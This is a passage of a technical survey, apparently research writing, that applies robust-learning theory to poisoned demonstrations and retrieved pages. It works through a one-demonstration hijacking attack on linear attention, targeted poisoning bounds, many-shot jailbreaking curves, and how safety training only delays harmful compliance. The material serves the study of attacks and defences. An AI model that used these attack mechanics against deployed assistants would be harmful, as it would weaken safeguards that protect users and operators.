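The limit assumes that the learner gives one fixed answer to each question. A learner that flips a fair coin for Mondays is wrong on only 5% of questions, whichever rule is true. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) proves that randomizing answers halves the best possible error in general, which is ε/(1 − ε) without randomization. A language model randomizes in this sense when it samples its answer from its probabilities, but not when it always gives the highest-scoring answer. However, the improvement is in average error, so a coin flip is little help to a visitor who wants to know whether to come on Monday.

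Theorists call random corruption of this kind malicious noise. In a stronger model, nasty noise, the attacker sees all the honest examples before choosing which to replace, and so can delete the most informative ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (Blanc, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the two for learners with realistic computing time. If the learner must work for any input distribution, the two are essentially equivalent. If the distribution is fixed, the amounts of noise such learners can tolerate may differ by any factor, under a standard cryptographic assumption. A page planted in a search lies between the two models, because the honest page it displaces is neither random nor chosen by the reseller.

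That comparison also shows why it helps to notice contradictions. Some learners ignore them, giving the same output if someone adds an input twice, once with each label. The Bayesian sum from the previous section does this when the two terms are equal and opposite, because they cancel. For such learners, Blanc and colleagues could transfer guarantees from malicious to nasty noise only at slightly less than half the noise rate. They also constructed a problem on which a learner that treats contradictions as evidence of tampering tolerates more malicious noise than any learner that ignores them. Similarly, an assistant that notices incompatible prices on two pages can tell that at least one page is wrong, but averaging the prices would hide the conflict.

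A later paper, *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (Klivans, Tikhonov and colleagues, 2026), gives an efficient method against a version of the stronger attacker called bounded contamination, in which the attacker sees n honest examples and replaces up to εn of them. The error of the obvious defense, choosing the rule that best fits the corrupted data, can reach 2ε because that rule may be wrong on as many as εn of the remaining honest examples and also on the εn that the attacker removed, which the learner never sees.

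Blanc showed that a randomized learner can reduce the error to ε plus a small excess. For each candidate rule, the learner estimates how much corruption it would have taken to produce the observed data if that rule were true. It then looks for a randomized answer that disagrees with each candidate by at most that amount plus the excess. The true rule is one of the candidates and needed only ε of corruption, so the answer disagrees with it by about ε. Blanc had no efficient way to do this search, but Klivans and colleagues found one that works given a subroutine for finding the best-fitting rule for any dataset. For some problems, such as linear classifiers on normally distributed inputs, their method doesn't need the subroutine.

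The method also needs a clean sample of inputs without labels, which an operator might take from a log of earlier questions. Supplying enough examples is harder. The number required grows with the fourth power of one over the excess, and with the VC dimension of the class of rules, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can label in every possible way. For an excess of 0.1, the method needs about 10,000 times the VC dimension, ignoring constants and logarithms. Ten retrieved pages are far too few, and there is no reason to expect a model to run this algorithm even with thousands of demonstrations in its context.

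### When the attacker knows the question

In targeted poisoning, the attacker knows the test question and wants only that answer to be wrong. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke, Mahmoody and colleagues (2022) assumed that the attacker also sees the honest examples and then replaces up to a fraction ε of them. The learner doesn't know which question the attacker is targeting. If some rule in the class fits the honest data perfectly, the best achievable error is of order dε, where d is the VC dimension.

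The factor d appears because the attacker can concentrate on one topic. Suppose there are 1,000 examples, the attacker can replace ten, and 10% of examples and questions concern 20 rare topics. Each rare topic has about five examples, and examples on one topic don't help with another. An attacker who doesn't know the question can relabel every example for about two rare topics, which account for 1% of questions. An attacker who knows the question can relabel every example on whichever rare topic it concerns. A learner that follows its examples then gets nearly all the rare-topic questions wrong, which is close to 10% of all questions, and a learner that ignores them can only guess.

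The upper bound comes from a learner that divides its examples into about 7εn groups, trains on each group separately and takes a majority vote. One corrupted example can affect only one group, so the attacker can influence about a seventh of the votes. (Partition certificates rely on the same fact.) The learner's error is at most 42dε. Hanneke and colleagues did not try to find the best constant, but with 42 the bound gives no guarantee for short contexts. Even with d = 1, it is informative only if ε is below 1/42, or about 2.4%, and one poisoned page in ten makes ε 10%.

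The threat model suits indirect injection better than Kearns and Li's does, since the reseller can roughly predict the visitor's question. As in the example with rare topics, the learner's safety depends on the number of honest items on the same question, and the size of the whole collection matters little. A famous museum with hundreds of pages about its prices is safer than an obscure one with three. But the reseller can only guess the question and doesn't see the honest pages in advance, so the model doesn't fit perfectly. This weaker attacker may do less damage than the lower bound, but the upper bound still holds.

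Honest pages often conflict because prices change and some visitors get discounts, so no rule fits all the honest data. This makes targeted attacks stronger. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues, 2025) proves that the unavoidable error beyond the best rule's is of order √(dε), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 1 and ε = 1%, that is of order 10% instead of 1%.

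The proof starts from a guessing game. The learner sees many tosses of a coin and must predict one more toss, which the attacker already knows. Suppose the coin is fair and the learner sees 10,000 tosses. The number of heads typically differs from 5,000 by about 50, so an attacker who can alter 100 tosses can almost always make the majority disagree with the toss being predicted. A learner that predicts the majority will then be wrong more than 95% of the time, instead of 50%.

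Randomization helps here if the learner's probability of predicting heads rises gradually with the share of heads, because 100 altered tosses then change that probability only a little. But if it rises too gradually, the learner does badly on unaltered tosses of a biased coin, and the best compromise has an error of order √ε. Chornomaz and colleagues also showed that the learner can be designed so that the attacker gains nothing from seeing its random choices in advance.

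Sampling from a model's probabilities does not by itself produce such a gradual rise. In the worked Bayesian example, where each demonstration changed the log-odds by 0.5, replacing four honest demonstrations with poisoned ones would raise the probability of the attacker's task from 12% to 88%. In a long context with evidence that strong, a model that samples is hardly safer than one that follows the majority.

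### When honest items are in the minority

An attacker who publishes many pages may supply most of what a search returns. No method can then reliably pick out the correct answer from the pages alone. In list-decodable learning, the learner instead returns a short list of answers and guarantees only that at least one is accurate.

The list can be short because a planted group must be about as large and as consistent with itself as the honest group to be equally credible. If the honest share is 1 − ε, only about 1/(1 − ε) groups of that size fit in the data. Suppose three of ten pages give the true price of 12 euros, three give 25 and four give 30. The learner can list all three prices, but it can't identify the true one by counting pages, because the most common price is false.

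Charikar and colleagues gave an efficient algorithm for estimating means in many dimensions and proved that it returns a list of estimates, at least one of which is close to the true mean. Planted items that resemble the honest ones can bias the result only slightly, while very different items form a separate cluster that the algorithm can identify. When at least 51% of the data are honest, one estimate is enough. As the honest share shrinks below that, the list gets longer and its best estimate gets less accurate.

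A small set of trusted data can then identify the right entry in the list. In Charikar and colleagues' semi-verified model, the learner also has a few items verified to come from the honest distribution. Choosing among m candidates takes about log m verified items, and in some problems one is enough. In the example, a single price that someone has confirmed with the museum identifies 12 euros as the right price. Choosing an entry this way doesn't make it more accurate. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) notes that earlier methods produced only rough lists, so learners that combined them with verified data inherited the error.

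The system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, resembles a verified set because it is short, it comes from a known source, and an outside attacker usually cannot change it. If it contains the museum's official price or a few checked demonstrations, it can help a model choose among conflicting pages, much as verified data would.

However, most of a system prompt is not a sample of honest data. An instruction to be concise gives no information about ticket prices, and the theorem doesn't cover it. Other instructions, such as one that forbids recommending outside shops, can do more than any sample could because they rule out a behavior directly, while a verified item is only evidence about the right answer. The theorem also assumes that the learner knows which items are verified and uses them to choose from a list. A language model reads the system prompt and the reseller's page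 in the same sequence, and its architecture doesn't guarantee that it will rank the prompt above the page.

### Which results carry over

When a real attacker can do more than a theorem's threat model allows, the lower bound still holds but the upper bound may not. The lower bound holds because the attacker can always choose the weaker attack. Injecting commands is an extra option of this kind, so the lower bound still applies to a model that receives them, though they can make the model perform far worse than the bound requires.

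Upper bounds hold only for particular algorithms. The median, the vote among groups and robust gradient descent have guarantees because of how they combine items, and a language model may not combine items in any of those ways. Blanc also proved that no single learner reaches the optimal error for both malicious noise and corruption of labels alone. A pretrained model is one fixed procedure, so it cannot be optimal against both. An operator can still get some of the guarantees by running a suitable algorithm outside the model, for example by extracting a price from each page separately and taking the median.

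Most upper bounds on error also assume that honest items are independent, but pages often copy one another. Nine pages that took the price from the same travel guide amount to one observation, and an attacker who corrupts the guide corrupts all nine. Ruwanpathirana and Tyagi (2026) note in *RobustLDS* that theorists understand robust learning much less well when the data are dependent. They studied a system in which each state depends on the previous one, as each step of an AI agent's work depends on earlier steps. One corrupted state can spoil both the transition into it and the transition out of it. Their error bound covers only an attacker who chooses which positions to corrupt without seeing the data. Chen and colleagues have a guarantee for a related problem, in which an adversary chooses each new input after seeing the learner's earlier answers. Their guarantee depends on the corruption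 occurring in random rounds and affecting only the responses.

| Assumption | Results that need it | In a context |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker controls at most k of n items | Upper bounds | Holds if the operator limits how many items one outsider can supply |
| Corruption strikes at random | Guarantees for regression | Usually fails, since search favors pages written for the question |
| The attacker knows the question | Targeted lower bounds | Roughly holds for retrieval |
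| Honest items are independent | Most upper bounds on error | Often fails for web pages; more plausible for separately written demonstrations |
| Trusted items come from the honest distribution | Semi-verified learning | Holds for checked demonstrations, not for general instructions |
| Only corruptible items identify the task | Lower bounds | Depends on what the weights and the system prompt already supply |

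### What the weights already contain

The last assumption matters most for a pretrained model. In the Monday example, the learner fails because both rules are possible and the data fit them equally well. But a pretrained model may already have information about museums in its weights. Suppose its prior odds are 20 to 1 that this museum closes on Mondays. The evidence from the 100 examples on each side cancels out, so the odds remain 20 to 1. If the museum does close on Mondays, the model answers correctly despite a level of corruption that would cause a learner without prior knowledge to fail.

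The theorem still holds, because the same model would be wrong if the museum opened on Mondays. Kearns and Li require a learner to succeed whichever rule is true, whereas a model with a strong prior loses accuracy when the true rule is unlikely under that prior. This can be worthwhile when the weights favor the true rule. For targeted poisoning, the benefit is a smaller factor d, because the more rules the weights exclude, the fewer topics the attacker can exploit. If the weights leave only one rule, no change to the context can alter the answer, but the model can't learn anything from the context either.

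Prior knowledge can also favor the attacker. Developers train assistants to follow instructions, so an assistant may heavily weigh a sentence that looks like an instruction before it considers the source. Operators add retrieval mainly to supply facts the model didn't learn in training, such as this month's ticket price. On those questions, the model has little prior knowledge to counter a planted page, so the lower bounds apply almost in full.

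## Forcing a prediction with one corrupted example

When the rule behind a set of demonstrations is new each time, a model must get the answer from its context rather than from prior knowledge. Anwar, von Oswald and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens*, studied how much control an attacker gains in this setting by corrupting a single demonstration. In this hijacking attack, the attacker picks a number in advance and succeeds if the model predicts it.

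Each problem in the study has its own rule, a list w of 20 random weights. The context holds 40 demonstrations, each with an input x of 20 random numbers and its exact label y = w · x, followed by a new input for the model to label. Anwar and colleagues tested a single layer of linear attention and small transformers with the GPT-2 architecture. The transformers had 2 to 16 layers and at most 13 million parameters, and were trained only on such problems. A label attack changes only a demonstration's label, a feature attack changes only its input, and a joint attack changes both.

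### One pair is enough for linear attention

The study's theorem concerns a linear layer trained as in the work of Zhang, Frei and Bartlett. An attacker can make the layer predict any number exactly, at every stage of training, by replacing any one demonstration with a suitable input-label pair. The attacker can take an ordinary random input and choose the label, or keep any nonzero label and choose the input. The exceptions, such as a random input exactly perpendicular to the query, have probability zero.

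The proof rearranges the one-step formula, in which the prediction is the average of the contributions yᵢ(xᵢ · x_query). Let R be the sum of the contributions from the other n − 1 demonstrations, and let t be the attacker's target. The attacker needs (R + y_adv(x_adv · x_query))/n to equal t, so the label must be

y_adv = (nt − R) / (x_adv · x_query).

For a layer with the correction matrix Γ, Γ⁻¹x_query takes the place of x_query.

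Suppose the rule is w = (2, 1), the query is (1, 0), and the context has four honest demonstrations.

| Input | Label | Input · query | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| (1, −1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (−1, 1) | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| (−1, −1) | −3 | −1 | 3 |

The contributions average 2, which is the correct answer. An attacker who controls the second demonstration wants the layer to predict 10. The contributions must then add up to 40, and the other three total 7, so the attacker changes the label from 1 to 33. If the label has to stay at 1, changing the input to (33, 0) has the same effect.

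A label of 33 stands out among labels between −3 and 3, but the layer averages it in with the rest. Anwar and colleagues attribute the weakness to the layer's inability to identify and remove outliers. They note that ordinary least squares, the textbook method for fitting a linear rule, has a similar problem.

To hit the target exactly, the attacker must know the query and the honest demonstrations, because R depends on both. An attacker who only wants a badly wrong answer needs only a rough guess of them.

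### Limiting the size of each item

R is roughly n − 1 times the honest prediction, so the required label, nt − R, is roughly n times the distance the attacker wants to move the prediction. The label therefore has to grow in proportion to the length of the context. If each of the four demonstrations appears ten times, forcing a prediction of 10 requires a label of 321.

Suppose instead that the operator's software rejects labels outside the range −3 to 3, and that the attacker cannot alter inputs. No contribution can exceed 3, so the attacker cannot force a prediction of 10, however many labels they corrupt. They can still bring the prediction from 2 down to 0 by reversing the signs of labels equal to 3 or −3. Each reversal turns a contribution of 3 into −3 and lowers the prediction by 6/n, so the attacker must corrupt at least a third of the demonstrations.

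| Demonstrations (n) | One label that forces a prediction of 10 | Labels to reverse for a prediction of 0 or less |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33 | 2 (50%) |
| 40 | 321 | 14 (35%) |
| 400 | 3,201 | 134 (33.5%) |

If no demonstration can contribute more than B in either direction, then k corrupted demonstrations shift the prediction by at most 2Bk/n, or 2Bε. With this limit, an attacker who could otherwise force a prediction with one corrupted demonstration must corrupt a fixed share of the context.

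That share can be small when inputs have many dimensions. In the 20-dimensional problems, the typical length of an input and the typical size of a label are both √20, or about 4.5. Honest inputs point in all directions, so their contributions are typically around 20 in size. An input of ordinary length with an ordinary label contributes about 89 if the attacker points it straight at the query. Shifting the average of 40 demonstrations by 4.5 requires a total change of about 180, or two such inputs. The attacker therefore needs 5% of the demonstrations, or 1/d in d dimensions. This fits the finding from targeted poisoning theory that the damage grows with d.

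The same arithmetic may explain why inputs are more useful to an attacker than labels. One well-aimed input of twice the ordinary length can produce this shift by itself. With a random input, the label would typically have to be about 40, which is nine times its ordinary size and much easier for a filter to catch.

In *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025) object that the theorem lets the attacker use any real number, whereas an attack on a language model must consist of tokens from a limited vocabulary. Their own analysis caps how far the attacker can move each input.

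Classification restricts labels to a fixed set. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *How Can Mamba Learn In Context with Outliers and Generalize Provably?*, proved that a one-layer linear transformer can classify reliably only when fewer than half of its demonstrations contain outliers. A simple average of +1 and −1 labels has the same threshold. Mamba, an alternative to the transformer, adds a nonlinear gate that can learn to suppress corrupted demonstrations, so it can stay accurate even when nearly all of them are corrupted. The guarantee requires the outliers to be combinations of outliers from training, a condition that an attacker would try to violate.

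### Attacks on trained transformers

The GPT-2-style models have no simple formula to rearrange, so Anwar and colleagues searched for attacks by gradient descent. They chose demonstrations at random, set the parts under attack to zero, and adjusted those parts over 100 steps to bring the prediction closer to the target. This requires access to the model's weights. In the main tests, the target came from a rule perpendicular to the true one, so the uncorrupted demonstrations did not support it.

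In tests on 8-layer models, corrupting one input was usually enough to bring the prediction very close to the target. Label attacks generally had to corrupt several demonstrations, although one label is enough against the linear layer. Joint attacks worked slightly better than feature attacks, especially when the attacker controlled only one demonstration.

Corrupting a label may have worked less well than corrupting an input partly because the search was limited. The least-squares prediction is linear in the labels, so changing one label can generally force any answer. Yet when Anwar and colleagues ran a similar search against least squares, single-label attacks also did much worse than single-input attacks with the same amount of computation. A model may therefore be vulnerable to one corrupted label even if the search fails to find a label that works.

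Softmax, which the linear layer lacks, may also help the attacker. In *SSA* (2025), a 12-layer transformer trained on simple functions had to return each input unchanged. When the sequence began with 100, the model returned −0.28 for −1.09 and 2.15 for 0.78. The paper attributes these errors to softmax putting almost all the attention on a single token when a very large value is present. An attacker could exploit this with one oversized input that leaves the other 39 demonstrations with almost no weight. But this softmax effect wouldn't explain why labels are harder to exploit, because the GPT-2-style models read labels as separate tokens, which can also be oversized.

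Adding layers brought no consistent gain in robustness. Longer contexts helped when the number of corrupted demonstrations was fixed but made little difference when their proportion was fixed, so the proportion mattered more than the number in these models. An average over limited contributions would produce the same pattern, and a search of 100 steps does in effect limit how far the attacker can go. However, Anwar and colleagues trained a separate model for each context length, so each could have learned the right scaling for its own length, whereas a language model has to handle contexts of every length with the same weights.

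Random errors do much less harm than chosen ones. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Robustness of In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, gave GPT-2-style models similar 20-dimensional problems and added noise to every label. With Gaussian noise, performance stayed close to the noise-free level until the standard deviation reached about 0.45, roughly a tenth of a typical label. The models coped less well, and did worse than simple baselines, when only a random share of the labels received a fixed positive or negative error. This kind of noise is closer to poisoning.

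### Training on corrupted demonstrations

Adversarial training exposes a model to attacks while it learns. At each step, Anwar and colleagues attacked the model in its current state, then trained it to give the correct answer anyway. They tried this both from the start and as a shorter round of fine-tuning after ordinary training, and the two approaches worked about equally well.

Models that trained with 3 corrupted demonstrations out of 40 also became much more robust to 7, most clearly for feature and joint attacks. Protection carried over only partly between types of attack. Training against feature attacks helped a great deal against joint attacks, which use the same 20 input numbers plus the label, but only modestly against label attacks. Accuracy on clean prompts fell moderately after training against label attacks and very little after training against the other two.

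Anwar and colleagues found this success surprising, because researchers have long struggled to design regression methods that withstand an attacker who adapts to the data. The result depends on the attacks they tried, which used 5 search steps in training and 100 in testing. A better search might find weaknesses that theirs missed. Kumano (2026) notes in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* that many earlier defenses against adversarial examples failed in this way. Kumano also proves that adversarial training can reduce accuracy on clean inputs even with unlimited data, in a setting where the attacker alters the query but not the demonstrations.

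Fu and colleagues offer some theoretical support for the generalization from 3 to 7. Their attacker adds demonstrations with correct labels but altered inputs to the end of the context. For a linear layer trained against k_train of these demonstrations and tested against k_test, they prove an upper bound on the error that depends on √k_test / k_train. To keep the bound at the same order, k_train only has to grow with the square root of k_test. The proof relies on the cap on each input and doesn't determine the actual error.

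### Attacks that do not carry over

If a trained transformer performs gradient descent on its demonstrations, an attack computed for gradient descent should also work on the transformer. Anwar and colleagues used the theorem's formulas to build such attacks. A linear layer trained in the ordinary way predicted almost exactly the number the attacker chose. The GPT-2-style models made large errors but did not predict that number, whatever their depth.

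Results with least squares were more mixed. Attacks built for least squares led some of the transformers, but not others, to similar predictions. Attacks built for transformers led least squares to very different predictions from the transformers'. In both directions, the predictions differed more as the target moved further from what the honest demonstrations supported. The transformers therefore seem to have weaknesses that least squares lacks.

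Attacks did not transfer reliably even between transformers. Those built for one 3-layer or 6-layer model usually worked on another of the same size, but transfer got worse as the models got larger, even between models that differed only in their random starting weights. Such models may have learned different methods for the same task, but Anwar and colleagues caution that they compared only outputs, so the models could also be using one method with different settings.

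*Towards Learning High-Precision Least Squares Algorithms with Sequence Models* (2025) found a similar divergence without an attacker. Making the inputs to a trained 12-layer transformer ten times larger multiplied its squared error by 10⁸. Gradient descent from zero and least squares are both linear in the labels, so labels ten times larger would multiply their squared errors by 100. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) still sums up earlier work as finding that the transformer's method is basically gradient descent. The transformer and gradient descent may agree closely on ordinary inputs but differ on the unusual ones that an attacker would choose.

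The theorem is about averaging, so it applies to a real model only as far as that model averages. An attacker can't rely on the theorem's formula to produce a chosen answer, though it may still cause a wrong one. Poor transfer between models also gives limited protection to users of an open model, because they all run the same weights, and an attacker can download those weights and search for an attack on that exact model.

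### Misleading a model with true statements

Depth did help in a related study, where the misleading examples were true. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Transformers against Context Hijacking for Linear Classification*, asked GPT-2 to complete a sentence about the tennis player Rafael Nadal's best sport. All versions correctly answered "tennis", but changed to "basketball" after enough repetitions of the statement that Nadal is not good at basketball. The 12-layer version needed two repetitions, the 24-layer version eight and the 36-layer version eleven. Across four types of question, the average number of repetitions rose with depth. However, the deeper versions are also larger in other ways, and the averages leave out questions on which no tested number of repetitions changed the answer.

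To explain this, Li and colleagues studied a classification problem in which the correct rule varies from task to task but stays near a common average. The best starting weights point along that average, so the model is usually right even without any context. The attacker fills the context with N copies of one example, which lies as close as possible to the query but just across the boundary between the classes. Its label is correct but opposite to the query's. There are no other demonstrations, so ε = 1 throughout, and the attack succeeds when N is large enough to overcome what the model already knew.

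A linear transformer with L layers can carry out L steps of gradient descent from those starting weights. Li and colleagues show that the best step size is proportional to 1/(nL), up to logarithmic factors, where n is the number of demonstrations per prompt in training. Deeper models thus take more steps, but smaller ones. The upper bound on the error falls as the quantity

(1 − a/L)ᴸ

rises, where a is roughly proportional to Nd/n. For a = 0.8, this quantity is 0.20 with one layer, 0.36 with two and 0.43 with eight, and it can never exceed 0.45. In this bound, then, most of the benefit of depth comes from the first few layers. More misleading examples increase a and weaken the guarantee, while longer prompts in training reduce it.

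The step size is fixed after training, so the number of misleading examples matters rather than their share. This is the version of gradient descent that behaves like the Bayesian sum. Experiments with linear transformers and with GPT-2-style models much like those of Anwar and colleagues agreed with the theory. Accuracy fell toward 50% as the number of misleading examples grew, but more slowly in deeper models.

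The two studies used similar architectures, so the type of model probably does not explain why only one found a benefit from depth. A more likely reason is that Anwar and colleagues gave the attacker more freedom, running a new search for each model, whereas Li and colleagues used the same kind of example against every model. A deeper model can resist a standard attack better and still have a weak point that a search will find. Another possible reason is that the models in the classification study had correct prior knowledge, which smaller steps help preserve, while those in the regression study had none. Running both attacks on the same models would help separate these explanations, but neither team did this.

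Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) proved in *Bigger Is Safer* that wider attention heads let a linear transformer tolerate larger shifts in the kind of task it receives, but their result does not cover corrupted demonstrations.

### From numbers to text

In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) found that a single corrupted demonstration can have more than a little effect on a language model, even though a label in text cannot be 321 times too large. They tested four models with up to eight billion parameters on tasks that the models could solve only by using the demonstrations. In one task, the model had to work out which arithmetic operation the examples used, and the researchers changed one answer to fit a different operation.

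That one change cut accuracy by 16 percentage points on average across the experiments and by as much as 58 in the worst case. Performance still suffered when seven of the eight demonstrations were correct. In the arithmetic task, when the change turned a correct answer into a wrong one, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed the corrupted rule 81% of the time, whereas an average or a vote with equal weights would have favored the majority of the demonstrations.

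The damage also depended on the position of the corrupted demonstration. Jiao and colleagues traced this to attention heads (parallel units within an attention layer) that attend disproportionately to certain positions. Other heads, in later layers, shifted their support toward the corrupted rule. Switching off a small number of these heads improved performance by more than 10%. The linear layer in the theorem does not favor particular positions, but a language model can, so limiting what one item can contain does not by itself limit its influence on the model.

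Unlike the museum's ticket reseller, the attacker in the regression problems also knows the rest of the context and often the details of the model itself. But the reseller can write text that has no equivalent in regression, such as an instruction to ignore the other 39 demonstrations or do a different task. A corrupted pair of numbers can only misstate the rule, and the model treats it as one more example.

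## How attack success grows with the number of corrupted examples

One wrong example can mislead a language model about a rule of arithmetic, but an attacker who relies on demonstrations alone usually needs many to make it do something its developers trained it to refuse. Researchers can add demonstrations gradually, measure how the model responds, and plot a dose-response curve like those used in pharmacology. Such curves help determine whether the outcome depends on the number of corrupted examples (k), as it would if the model sums evidence, or on their share of the context (ε), as it would if the model averages the evidence.

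### The power law in many-shot jailbreaking

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do what its safety training taught it to refuse. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled prompts with up to hundreds of made-up exchanges in which an assistant behaves badly, then added their own request. The attack became feasible when developers lengthened their models' context windows. It worked on widely used models, and led Claude 2.0 to insult users and give instructions for building weapons. The attacker is normally the user, so this is direct injection, but the made-up exchanges affect the model as poisoned training examples would.

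Anil and colleagues plotted the number of demonstrations, n, against the negative log-likelihood of a harmful response. If the model gives that response a probability of p, its negative log-likelihood is −log p, which is large for an unlikely response and zero for a certain one. The results followed a power law:

−log p = C n^(−s).

On a graph with logarithmic scales on both axes, this is a downward-sloping straight line. The exponent s sets how steep the line is, and the intercept C is its height at n = 1. The table shows the probability of a harmful response for invented values, assuming the response is a single word such as "yes".

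| Demonstrations (n) | C = 4, s = 0.5 | C = 8, s = 0.5 | C = 4, s = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 14% | 1.8% | 5.9% |
| 16 | 37% | 14% | 14% |
| 64 | 61% | 37% | 24% |
| 256 | 78% | 61% | 37% |

With C = 4 and s = 0.5, the attacker needs 64 demonstrations to reach 61% success. Doubling C raises the number needed to 256, while halving s instead raises it to 4,096. A defense that only raises the intercept multiplies the number of demonstrations needed by a fixed factor, which a longer context window can make up for. Flattening the slope gives more protection the more demonstrations the attacker would otherwise need.

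According to co-author Rylan Schaeffer, fine-tuning the models raised the number of demonstrations an attacker needed but didn't change the scaling law. Modifying the prompt before the model read it worked better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%. Schaeffer also noted that learning from harmless demonstrations often follows the same kind of power law. This makes the attack hard to remove without also weakening an ability that users want.

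A year later, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) replicated the curve in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* but found that fine-tuning had a different effect. When they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct up to 48 demonstrations of harmful answers or insults, the negative log-likelihood again fell along a power law. They then fine-tuned the model on about 4,000 examples, a mix of ordinary conversations and attacks that end in a proper response.

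The slope comparison used attacks with invented speaker labels, on the assumption that the operator's software strips out the official ones. On one of four test sets, fine-tuning flattened the slope from −0.022 to −0.013. On the other three, the slope changed from slightly negative to slightly positive, so additional demonstrations no longer helped the attacker. These results are encouraging, but they come from one small model and from test attacks about as long as those in training. It is unknown whether the line would stay flat at 500 demonstrations.

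These experiments cannot settle whether attack success depends on the number of harmful demonstrations or their fraction, because every demonstration is harmful, so ε = 1 at every point on the curve. The rising curve rules out a plain average, which would give the same answer after one demonstration as after a hundred. But a model that averages while treating its prior as 20 honest demonstrations would also produce a rising curve, since the harmful share would grow from 1/21 with one demonstration to 100/120 with a hundred. Only contexts that mix honest and harmful demonstrations can separate the two explanations.

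### A Bayesian version of the curve

The power law describes the curve without explaining it. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived an alternative from Bayes' rule. Simplified to two tasks, the attacker's task A and the honest task H, their law gives the probability of another harmful response after n harmful demonstrations as

p(n) = [ρ_A P_A^(Kn+1) + ρ_H P_H^(Kn+1)] / [ρ_A P_A^(Kn) + ρ_H P_H^(Kn)].

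Here ρ_A and ρ_H are the prior probabilities of the two tasks, and P_A and P_H are the probabilities of a harmful response under each task. The constant K measures how efficiently the model learns from each demonstration. An ideal learner that updates once per demonstration has K = 1.

The formula averages P_A and P_H, weighting each by the probability of its task after n demonstrations. As in the earlier Bayesian sum, each demonstration raises the log-odds of the attacker's task by a constant amount, here K log(P_A / P_H). As n grows, p(n) approaches P_A, no matter how small ρ_A was.

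This makes the law relevant to safety training. Suppose the log-odds start at −10, P_A is 0.9, P_H is 0.01 and K is 1/9, so that each demonstration adds 0.5. Suppose safety training then divides the prior odds of the attacker's task by 1,000 and changes nothing else.

| Demonstrations (n) | Harmful response before safety training | After safety training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 2% | 1% |
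| 20 | 46% | 1% |
| 30 | 89% | 13% |
| 40 | 90% | 86% |
| 50 | 90% | 90% |

The training only delayed the rise by 14 demonstrations, although a test with 20 demonstrations would suggest that it had removed the behavior. Making the prior odds a million times lower would delay the rise by 28. The power law gives a less pessimistic prediction, because raising the intercept multiplies the number of demonstrations an attacker needs, while lowering the prior adds a fixed number.

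Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. By their law's estimates, the tuned model had a lower prior for unsafe behavior, but with enough demonstrations the probability of the unsafe task still rose to its maximum. They concluded that instruction tuning changes the probability the model assigns to a harmful task, but not its ability to do the task. In small models they trained on synthetic text, modest fine-tuning also changed mainly the prior, and larger models needed more fine-tuning to shift it. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, also changed the models' ability to do the tasks.

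These estimates depend on the Bayesian law being right, which the fits don't establish. On synthetic data, that law best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%, with an error of 0.049 compared with 0.062 for the power law. On seven real models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, most differences between the laws were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues say they haven't proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

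The flattened slopes in Ackerman and Panickssery's experiment are also hard to explain by a lower prior alone, which would delay the rise in attack success but not prevent it. Their fine-tuning may have taught the model a new task, in which a conversation full of harmful answers ends with a refusal. The harmful demonstrations would be equally probable under that task and the attacker's task, so they would no longer be evidence for the attacker's task over the new one.

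### Mixing harmful and harmless examples

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, ran the kind of experiment that can separate count from fraction. In their harmful demonstrations, an assistant helpfully answers a harmful request. In their harmless ones, it helpfully answers an ordinary request. They tested three hypotheses about how the two kinds combine:

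- Under the total-count hypothesis, the model learns that "the assistant complies", so both kinds of demonstration have the same effect.
- Under the harmful-count hypothesis, only the number of harmful demonstrations matters, because the model already answers ordinary requests and learns nothing from seeing it done.
- Under the joint-count hypothesis, both kinds matter but differently. Harmless demonstrations may amplify the attack by encouraging cooperation or dilute it by reinforcing the model's usual behavior.

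The demonstrations appeared in the context as earlier turns of the conversation, normally with the harmless ones first. One of 1,404 harmful questions followed, and each question was asked with two random sets of demonstrations. A separate model judged whether each reply was a refusal, and the compliance rate was the share of replies that were not refusals.

To test the total-count hypothesis, Dai and Patel fixed the total number of demonstrations at values from 4 to 128 and varied the harmful share ε from 0 to 1 at each total. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, compliance generally rose with ε, and the differences were significant at every total. GPT-OSS-20B resisted the attack throughout, and its compliance rate varied little, though the differences were still significant at most totals, including the largest. When the harmless examples were rewritten versions of the harmful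 requests, GPT-OSS showed no significant difference at any total. These results are therefore strong evidence against the total-count hypothesis in the first three models, but only weak evidence against it in GPT-OSS.

This test can't separate count from fraction, because with a fixed total both rise together. For that, Dai and Patel fixed the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones, which lowers ε while k stays the same. They summarized the results with a logistic regression:

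log-odds of compliance = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1),

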